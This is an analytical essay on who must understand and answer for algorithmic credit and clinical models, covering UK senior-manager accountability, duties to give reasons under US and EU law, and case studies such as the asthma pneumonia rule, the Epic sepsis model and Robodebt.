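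Five weeks later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI products that can act for people, for instance by moving their savings. The paper addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but the senior managers regime covers only people at regulated firms. If a bank offers customers an agent that a technology company built, the bank will have a named person who answers for it. The company that trained the model may have nobody in an equivalent position, even though its engineers know far more about why the agent acts as it does.

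### Reasonable steps for a model that changes every week

A senior manager who wants to obey the law may not know what it requires. Mills (2026) raised this problem in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech at the start of his review. He said the rules assumed that systems changed occasionally, behaved predictably and were the firm's own responsibility. He asked what reasonable steps look like when a model "updates weekly", contains parts that the firm doesn't control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrive.

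On the same day, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave senior managers answerable for AI failures. The review did not settle the matter, and the law firm CMS, in *The Mills Review*, still treats the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

Suppose a supplier updates a credit model every Monday and the lender validates it once a year, so the validators examine one version in 52. If the fault with blank incomes arrives in the second week, the lender could wrongly refuse people for most of a year while holding a recent and honest validation report. It is hard to say whether the head of lending took reasonable steps, because she did what managers have usually done but knew that the model would change.

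The senior manager has more control than this suggests. She could require the supplier to give notice of changes, keep the old version running until the new one has passed a fixed set of tests, or refuse weekly updates, since a credit model rarely needs to change so often. The standard also depends on what someone in her position could reasonably be expected to do. Lawyers who ask for more clarity are usually thinking of clients who want to know the least they must do, and a precise list from the FCA might soon be out of date.

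Vague requirements can leave a manager unsure what the regulator will ask for, and a manager in that position is likely to keep evidence of everything. Minutes, signed assurances and training certificates are easy to produce in an investigation. An engineer's knowledge of how the model handles an empty field is harder to document, so a cautious manager with a limited budget may spend it on records instead of on that knowledge. Guidance could make this less likely by giving examples of questions that a senior manager should be able to get answered within a day, and by saying who should answer them.

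### Answering for what nobody could predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a deeper objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's operator or maker responsible for what it does because that person could predict and control its behaviour. Machines that learn during use can come to follow rules that no human wrote and nobody could have predicted. Their makers and operators then lack the knowledge and control needed for blame to be fair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

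On this argument, naming a senior manager would ensure that somebody suffers for the responsibility gap but would not close it. Mills, citing later work on such gaps, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who was really responsible for a decision made through AI.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft when they suddenly had to fly it by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish asks readers to consider also how automation had left the pilots with little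 practice and a confusing situation.

Her pilots had much less power over the system than a senior manager has. They were more like a loan officer who must approve 80 scores a day with no time to question any of them, and the regime was partly meant to stop firms from blaming such people. But a senior manager can end up in the same position. A board might give responsibility for AI to a head of operations who had opposed buying the tool and has no power to withdraw it. The firm would then have named a manager as required, and the people who chose the tool would be less likely to be held responsible.

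The best reply to Matthias is that a manager can answer for the decision to use a tool that nobody understood. We blame a drunk driver for an accident he was in no condition to prevent, because he was sober when he chose to start drinking without arranging another way home. A head of lending who can't predict what a model will do can still know that she can't. She can decide not to use it, cap the loans it approves, or have a person review every refusal. If she lets it refuse thousands of people without such protection, she has made an ordinary choice with a foreseeable risk.

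This argument also partly solves the problem of weekly updates, since a manager who leaves a changing model in use is still choosing to use it. The argument is weaker if the supplier concealed a fault or if she inherited the tool last month. And it supports blaming her only for the kinds of harm she should have expected. Everyone who buys a credit model knows it may refuse good customers, but she could hardly be blamed in the same way for a harm no one in the industry had imagined.

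The reply requires the manager to know how much her organisation doesn't know. If she wrongly believes that her engineers understand a model, she has not knowingly accepted the risk of using one they don't understand. So she needs at least one person who is competent enough to recognise when an explanation is missing, and who will tell her.

### Whether accountability changes conduct

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020 and concluded that it had led senior people to take more responsibility for their actions. Most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because firms were describing their own conduct to the authority that supervises them, and the evaluation included no comparable group of firms outside the regime and was not about AI.

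Geale told the Treasury Committee that firms were adopting AI cautiously, and he thought this was because of the regime: "The buck stops with an individual." Consistent with this, firms told Mills that clearer guidance would make them more confident about adopting autonomous systems. A cautious manager may insist on learning how a model works before she approves it, but another may avoid AI, or buy from a well-known supplier so that nobody can call her choice reckless.

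Geale told the committee, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that he knew of no intervention with a firm specifically over its management of AI. He did recall action against a high-cost, short-term credit firm that had not adequately understood what was happening inside its algorithm, which had led to poor results for customers. He named several rules that the FCA can use in such cases, including the senior managers regime, but did not say that any individual had been punished. The example shows that a regulator will act against a lender that does not understand its algorithm when customers have also suffered. It does not show whether a regulator would act against an equally ignorant firm whose measured results look good.

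A clearer case against an individual concerns ordinary software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. TSB had relied on a company in the same group to build and run the platform. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier adequately or obtained enough assurance that it was ready.

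Abarca's case shows that a senior manager cannot simply pass on a supplier's promise. A head of lending who buys a credit score should expect a regulator to ask what she did to check it. But the PRA criticised Abarca over supervision and assurance, and did not require him to have known how the platform worked. The head of lending could meet the same standard by commissioning an independent test of the score. If the testers filled in every field on every application, neither she nor they would learn how the software handles a blank field.

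## Whether the duty to give reasons requires an organisation to know them

If the law entitles a refused applicant to the real reasons, a lender can't answer her with default rates or accuracy figures. Here the four views begin to lead to different conduct. Anyone who thinks good results are enough has to show that the lender can meet the duty without employing anyone who understands the model, perhaps by having software write the reasons.

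### What US credit law demands

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, also requires a lender to give specific written reasons for any "adverse action", or to tell the applicant how to get them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she missed the pass mark or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough.

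The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, publishes official interpretations of Regulation B, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the relevant passages. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must do so even when the applicant won't see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted against her.

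The duty therefore covers why the model gave this applicant this output, but not the model's general rule or where it stops being reliable.

A federal appeals court wrote in 1983 that the notices both protect and educate consumers. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have less room to discriminate, and an applicant who learns the reason can improve her record or correct a mistake. If the invented lender's letter had named income as the reason, some of the 300 people refused over a blank income field could have corrected the mistake, because anyone with a decent salary would have known that something was wrong.

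### The two circulars and their withdrawal

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender can't state specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

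The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when none of those reasons is the real one. If a lender's model rejected an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. An appendix to Regulation B had already ruled out ticking whichever box came closest.

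The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025. Russell Vought, the acting director, gave three reasons: the agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding guidance. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, observes in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice contains no objection to the analysis or conclusions of any of the documents.

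The Act of Congress remains in force despite the CFPB's withdrawal of the circular. Regulation B and its official interpretation were not on the list of withdrawn documents, and the CFPB still publishes the paragraph on specific reasons. American lenders must therefore still give applicants accurate principal reasons, but they no longer have an official statement that ignorance of those reasons is no defence, or that somebody must check the explanation software. A lender could argue the opposite in court, but the rules on notices contain no exception for lenders who don't know their own reasons.

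The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement. The CFPB said it did not intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. It also pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, the banking agencies and the states have overlapping powers, and applicants can bring their own claims under the Act.

### An invented scorecard

A simple scorecard illustrates the legal duty to give reasons. Suppose a lender gives points for four factors and requires 120 out of a possible 200. One applicant scores as follows.

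| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Age of credit file | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Card use | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Recent enquiries | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 103 | 200 | 97 |

She is 17 points short. Ranked by points lost, the main reasons are her payment history and the age of her credit file. These are also the only factors that could each have changed the result on its own. Full marks for card use would have brought her score to 118, and full marks for enquiries to 105, both still too low.

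The lender can work out the exact reasons for a score because the scorecard only adds up the points for each factor. The applicant loses 50 points for her payment history whatever her other answers are, so the lender doesn't have to estimate how much it contributed. A clerk could do the calculation by hand, and a computer can print the right reasons on thousands of letters.

Even here the lender has to choose what to compare her with. The official interpretation of Regulation B describes comparing an applicant's scores with averages, such as those of applicants who only just passed, and accepts other methods if they give substantially similar results. Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 48 points for payment history, 12 for age of file, 50 for card use and 10 for enquiries. She would be 18 points behind on payment history, 5 behind on card use and 2 behind on age of file, so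 card use would become the second reason. A lender that ranks reasons by points lost should check how often comparing with averages would change the order.

The choice is harder when factors interact. A model might deduct 40 points for having both a missed payment and a credit file less than three years old, nothing for either alone, and 30 points for heavy card use. An applicant with all three loses 70 points, and the lender has to decide how much of the 40 to attribute to the missed payment.

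One method measures how many points she would have saved by changing each factor alone. The missed payment and the young file count for 40 points each under this method, and card use comes last with 30. Another method, which uses Shapley values, splits the 40 points equally between the missed payment and the young file because they caused that deduction together. Each then counts for 20, and card use becomes the main reason with 30.

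The engineer who built the model couldn't settle this by studying it more closely, because both calculations describe the model correctly. In this small case she could at least report the combination, by telling the applicant that the lender marked the application down for a missed payment on a new credit file. But a large machine-learned model may contain thousands of interactions, and a letter has room for only a few reasons, so somebody has to choose a method and be ready to defend it.

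### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the data that organisations hold about them. As part of that right, Article 15(1)(h) lets someone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right to this information is firmest for decisions that involve no human judgement and have legal or similarly serious effects.

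The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

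An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the woman who was scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earned the same value. The expert thought the firm would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The firm could not excuse itself by saying that its calculations were complicated. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

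They also suggested that the court in Vienna might accept a what-if explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is the most useful part of the ruling for people who rely on tests, because a clerk could produce such an explanation by changing one answer at a time and rerunning the model, without knowing how the model works.

But the clerk would have to run the right model. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the calculation that led to the refusal differed from the one the firm described to the woman, the firm must explain the difference. Rerunning the version with equal weights would only have repeated the wrong explanation, so somebody at the firm had to find out which calculation the phone company had relied on and why it gave a different answer.

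Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR, because it fixed the outcome of every case in advance.

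A firm can therefore sometimes withhold its method from a customer, but it must still be able to describe it to a judge. The duty fell on the company that produced the score. The Court had held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the agency's client relies heavily on it.

### Article 86 and its start date

The EU's AI Act adds a right against the deployer, which in a loan case is the lender. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including credit scoring, if the decision seriously affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU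 law already provides it.

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, so it still applies to a lender whose loan officers approve each refusal. But it may require less detail than American law. A loan officer could say that the model rated the applicant as high risk and that the lender requires a guarantor in such cases. That would clearly explain the decision but not the rating, and the Act doesn't specify whether the reasons for the rating are among the "main elements".

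Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case also reads the delay as limited to Chapter III.

An applicant might still struggle to use the right today. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so they don't yet apply to credit scoring. The exemption for older systems whose design stays much the same covers nearly the whole Act, not just the postponed duties. Read literally, it exempts every private lender's existing credit model. Until a court or regulator takes a different view, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, at least where the decision was fully automated.

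### Whether software can supply the reasons

On the more lenient reading of these laws, a lender need only buy explanation software and print the two or three factors the software picks for each refusal. This is practical for the invented lender, which refuses 4,000 people and can't ask an engineer about each of them. American law doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted, and the European judges discouraged explanations that cover every step. Lenders with scorecards can already print reasons automatically, which is unobjectionable because the arithmetic is exact.

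The main obstacle is that American law requires an organisation to give the factors actually scored, and European law requires it to give the principles actually applied. Neither law sets a tolerable share of false reasons. If a lender's software names the wrong main factor in 5% of 4,000 refusals, the lender will send 200 misleading letters, and some of the people who get them may spend months repairing the wrong part of their record.

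Regulation B excuses some mechanical, electronic and clerical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures for avoiding them. A lender could argue that the errors in the 200 letters qualify, but the exception seems a poor fit for a method that the lender chose knowing it was an approximation.

On the stricter reading, somebody must be able to vouch for the reasons. At its strictest, this would require a person who could trace every refusal through the model, but neither law goes that far. Both regulate the answer the applicant receives and let the lender decide how to arrive at it. If a supplier's software printed the correct reasons on every letter, the lender would have given accurate reasons even if none of its staff could explain how the software produced them. But the lender wouldn't know that it was obeying the law, and would have little evidence to give a court if an applicant disputed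 her letter.

A more moderate version requires someone who can show that the method correctly identifies the factors behind the model's decisions. She can do this for the scorecard by subtraction, but for an opaque model she might take 200 refusals, change the factor named in each letter, run the model again and see whether the score moves as the letter implies. She should also be able to explain how the method attributes the score to factors that interact, and why the lender chose that method.

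Most of this is only more testing, applied to the explanations instead of the scores, as supporters of testing could fairly reply. But such testing would miss the problem with the blank income field. The software lists income as the main reason for the refusal. When the tester changes the income from zero to £30,000, the model approves the loan, so the explanation passes. A court might well accept it too, since income is the factor that the model scored. Yet the applicant's income was never low. She left the box empty, and only a person who knows that the software turns blanks into zeros can tell her that.

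The moderate version fits the wording of both laws better than the lenient reading. It supports part of the view that someone inside must know the internal logic, because a lender needs at least one person who can connect a letter to what the model did. That person could be a consultant or work for the supplier, provided the lender can get an answer in time. A US lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application, and an organisation under the GDPR normally has a month from the request.

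### Who has to produce the answer

American law requires the lender to give reasons for a refusal, even if it bought the score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to pass on up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB noted that this list doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. A credit bureau can explain its own score, but it wouldn't know if the lender also refused the applicant because of the size of the loan.

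The work inside the lender naturally falls to several people. The model's developers, or the supplier's, know which inputs moved the score. Compliance staff put those inputs into plain words and check that the words are accurate. If the loan officer refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, software cannot supply the reasons because they are her own.

One person should be answerable for keeping the reasons in the letters consistent with what the model scores, because the two can diverge without worsening any performance figure. Suppose a supplier replaces the age of an applicant's oldest account with the average age of all her accounts. The letters would still cite "age of credit file", though the model no longer scores that. Default rates may even fall. The model owner is the obvious candidate, since she already answers for the model's use, but she would need advance notice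 of changes and someone who could explain them to her.

A European deployer may need more from its supplier than the AI Act's instructions, so it would be wise to have the contract require the supplier to help answer requests within the legal deadline. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, proposes official guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. People who received no proper explanation could then complain to the authorities. Such guidelines could improve the letters, but they wouldn't bind a court deciding whether an approximate reason is good enough.

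The most useful test case would concern an applicant who did what her rejection letter suggested. For example, a lender's explanation software might tell her that she would have got the loan with lower card use. She pays off her cards and applies again to the same model with everything else unchanged, but is rejected because the software wrongly described how the model treats scores near hers. The lender proves that the software is right 95% of the time. If the court finds for the lender, good average performance will be enough for explanations as well as for scores. If it finds for her, lenders will need a way to check each letter before sending it, and a person who can tell when it is wrong.

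## Whether knowing the logic catches failures that monitoring misses

Even where no law requires it, an organisation has good reason to pay someone to learn how its tool works if that person would find harmful faults that don't show up in the tool's performance figures. The blank income field in the invented lender example is one such fault, but the example can't show that such faults occur in practice. The best-documented real cases come from hospitals.

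### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

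The rule was true of the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to produce this difference. A hospital that relied on the rule to turn them away would have denied them the care that was saving them.

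Accuracy tests on past patients could not expose this, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care. Learning the pattern therefore improved a model's score. A hospital that separately counted deaths among asthma patients at home would eventually have detected the problem, but only after some had died.

The researchers who read the rule were still choosing a model for a clinical trial, so they could act before anyone was hurt. They knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had picked up the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

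Their worry proved justified two decades later, when Caruana's team trained a readable additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns that the original researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The team suspects that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker said the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of an ensemble of decision trees, so the hospital would have lost no accuracy by choosing the readable model.

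Caruana and colleagues also discovered a problem similar to the lender's blank income field, because the model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered zero for every normal or unmeasured heart rate.

The case is good evidence for the value of knowing a tool's logic, but the researchers found the fault indirectly. They read a different model trained on the same records and inferred that the neural network must have learned the same thing. They also had to know some medicine, since "asthma lowers risk" looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

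A supporter of testing could add that the network was easy to probe. The dataset had only 46 inputs, so a computer could change each one in turn on made-up patients and list the effects on one page, where a doctor would probably have noticed the effect of asthma. Checking combinations would take longer, because 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs. Probing would still teach the hospital about the model's logic, but through its outputs instead of its formula.

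### A fracture model that recognised the scanner

Knowing how a hospital works can be more useful than being able to interpret its AI model. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It detected fractures in new X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. But the researchers could also use the network's analysis of an X-ray to identify the scanner model perfectly and to predict fairly well whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

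Data on hospital procedures alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, perhaps because hospitals send urgent cases to particular departments and machines. To test whether the network was relying on such clues, the researchers paired each X-ray of a fractured hip with one of an unbroken hip, first from a similar patient and then from a similar patient scanned in similar circumstances.

| How the researchers matched the X-rays | AUC |
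|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| By age and sex | 0.76 |
| By all patient details, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| By patient details and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

In the last test, the network did little better than guessing. Ordinary monitoring at Mount Sinai could have kept showing an AUC of about 0.78 for as long as the hospitals used the same scanners and routines. A check by age and sex, which a careful hospital might well run, would also have been reassuring.

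Badgeley and colleagues exposed the problem with a test, without needing to read the network's weights, which supports relying on measurement. However, someone had to suspect that the scanner and the order mattered, and the test required records of both, which few monitoring reports include. The researchers were well placed to run it because they had built the model and held the records. A hospital that buys such a model could do the same matching with its own scanner records, but its supplier could not do it without them.

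The fault may not matter in every use. Badgeley and colleagues say that a model working alone might as well use any clue that helps. But a radiologist already knows that the patient has fallen and is in pain, so she may count the same evidence twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the network's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that allowed for the overlap.

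They also ran the matched test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, although the researchers had fewer details to match on. That model was also a neural network, but it had first learned to zoom in on the hip joint and used much sharper images. The New York researchers had shrunk each whole X-ray to 299 pixels square. An opaque model can evidently rely on the right features, and a well-designed test can provide good evidence that it does.

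### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A model can pass every accuracy test and still be unfit for its purpose if its developers trained it to predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

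Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill. Care costs £10,000 a year for each patient in the first group, but only £6,000 for each patient in the second, because they find it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts these costs to the penny has an error of zero. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above £8,000, it helps all of the first group and none of the second. The fault is in using cost as the target, so predicting cost more accurately would not reduce it.

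*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The paper calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This comparison was also a kind of outcomes analysis, with illness in place of cost. A health system with good medical records could have made it without knowing anything about the algorithm, but a manager who knew the target would have had a reason to. One line from the supplier saying that the score predicts next year's spending would have been enough for her to ask which patients get less care than they need. Knowing the target also helps in fixing the problem. A health system that had found only the gap could have stopped using the score, but the supplier could not train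 a better model until it knew that the target was at fault.

Employers can easily make the same mistake. If a hiring tool is trained to predict managers' ratings of new staff, and some managers underrate women, the tool will underrate women too. Checking its predictions against later ratings could still show that it is accurate, because those ratings have the same bias.

### The sepsis model that outsiders tested

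The strongest case for measurement involves a model that regularly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records to find this, and a hospital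 that had read their results could switch off the alerts without learning why the model was weak.

However, to decide what to measure, they needed to know something about how Epic had built the model. Singh explained that its developers had identified cases partly from billing codes, and had treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. His team instead used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition. A hospital that had checked the model against Epic's definition could have got Epic's result.

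Another Michigan team later measured how much this mattered, using data on 77,000 adults. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered, which would make its warnings of little use to those doctors.

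Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read if they can see the weights and inputs, but Epic's was proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the possible causes of the model's poor performance. A doctor who had seen the list of inputs could have asked on the first day why an early-warning system used antibiotics.

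Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that version 2 performed better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis, version 2's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90. Given these results, a hospital choosing between the versions should prefer version 2, even though it is harder to read.

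Those results still depend on how researchers define sepsis and which scores they count. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at nine hospitals around Boston without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition Epic had used in training, the AUC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, another test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. They took this method from the second Michigan team, so an explanation of why version 1 failed had led to a better test of version 2.

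The figures also leave out some patients. Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood-count result, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria within that hour without a result. An emergency department nurse needs to know about this limit more than the AUC.

Researchers could publish good measurements of the model, but only hospitals could replace it, and not all of them did. By August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 health organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, according to figures from Epic that Wong, Currey and colleagues report.

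### Robodebt, a flaw that people in government knew about

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of a rule that an official could apply with a pocket calculator. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. A computer took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
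2. It compared this average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the government invited the person to prove that she had not under-reported her earnings.
4. If she failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so under the rule she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Such cases were common. According to the ANU Reporter, analysis for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme showed that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted.

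The Department of Social Services knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 it received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ, a legal magazine, reports. But another department, Human Services, was developing the scheme. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

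By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Tribunals ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government paused the scheme in January 2017, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, concluded in April that the scheme was lawful. The scheme then resumed and ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

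The people who understood the flaw mostly lacked the power to stop the scheme. Lawyers could give advice but not make anyone follow it. Tribunal members could set aside one person's debt, but that didn't stop letters going to other people. The ministers on the Cabinet committee could have refused the proposal, but it didn't describe how the scheme would work. The lawyers had the competence that the American guidance of 2011 requires for effective challenge, but they lacked the influence it also requires.

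Some officials had both knowledge and seniority, but this did not prevent the failure either. The Royal Commission found that one general manager at Human Services knew about the averaging and the legal advice but did nothing to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he had intentionally misled officials in the other department in 2015, and that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

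Monitoring Robodebt would have given mixed results. The scheme would have looked like a success in a report on the number of debts and the money recovered, but like a failure in one on complaints and lost tribunal cases. The government had access to both kinds of information. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence for favouring either knowing the logic or monitoring, but strong evidence that an organisation can have both and ignore them.

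The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, and several of them would get existing knowledge to people able to act on it. It recommends that the version of a proposal that ministers see come with any legal advice about whether it needs new legislation. Human Services' successor should tell senior officers about tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and public servants should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Where the government automates decisions, it should also make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman.

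### An experiment that could settle it

Famous cases can't show whether monitoring or knowing the logic catches more faults, because a case becomes famous only after somebody has found the fault. Faults that both methods missed have left no record. In most of these cases, the same researchers had both the performance data and some knowledge of how the model worked, so it is hard to say how they would have done with only one.

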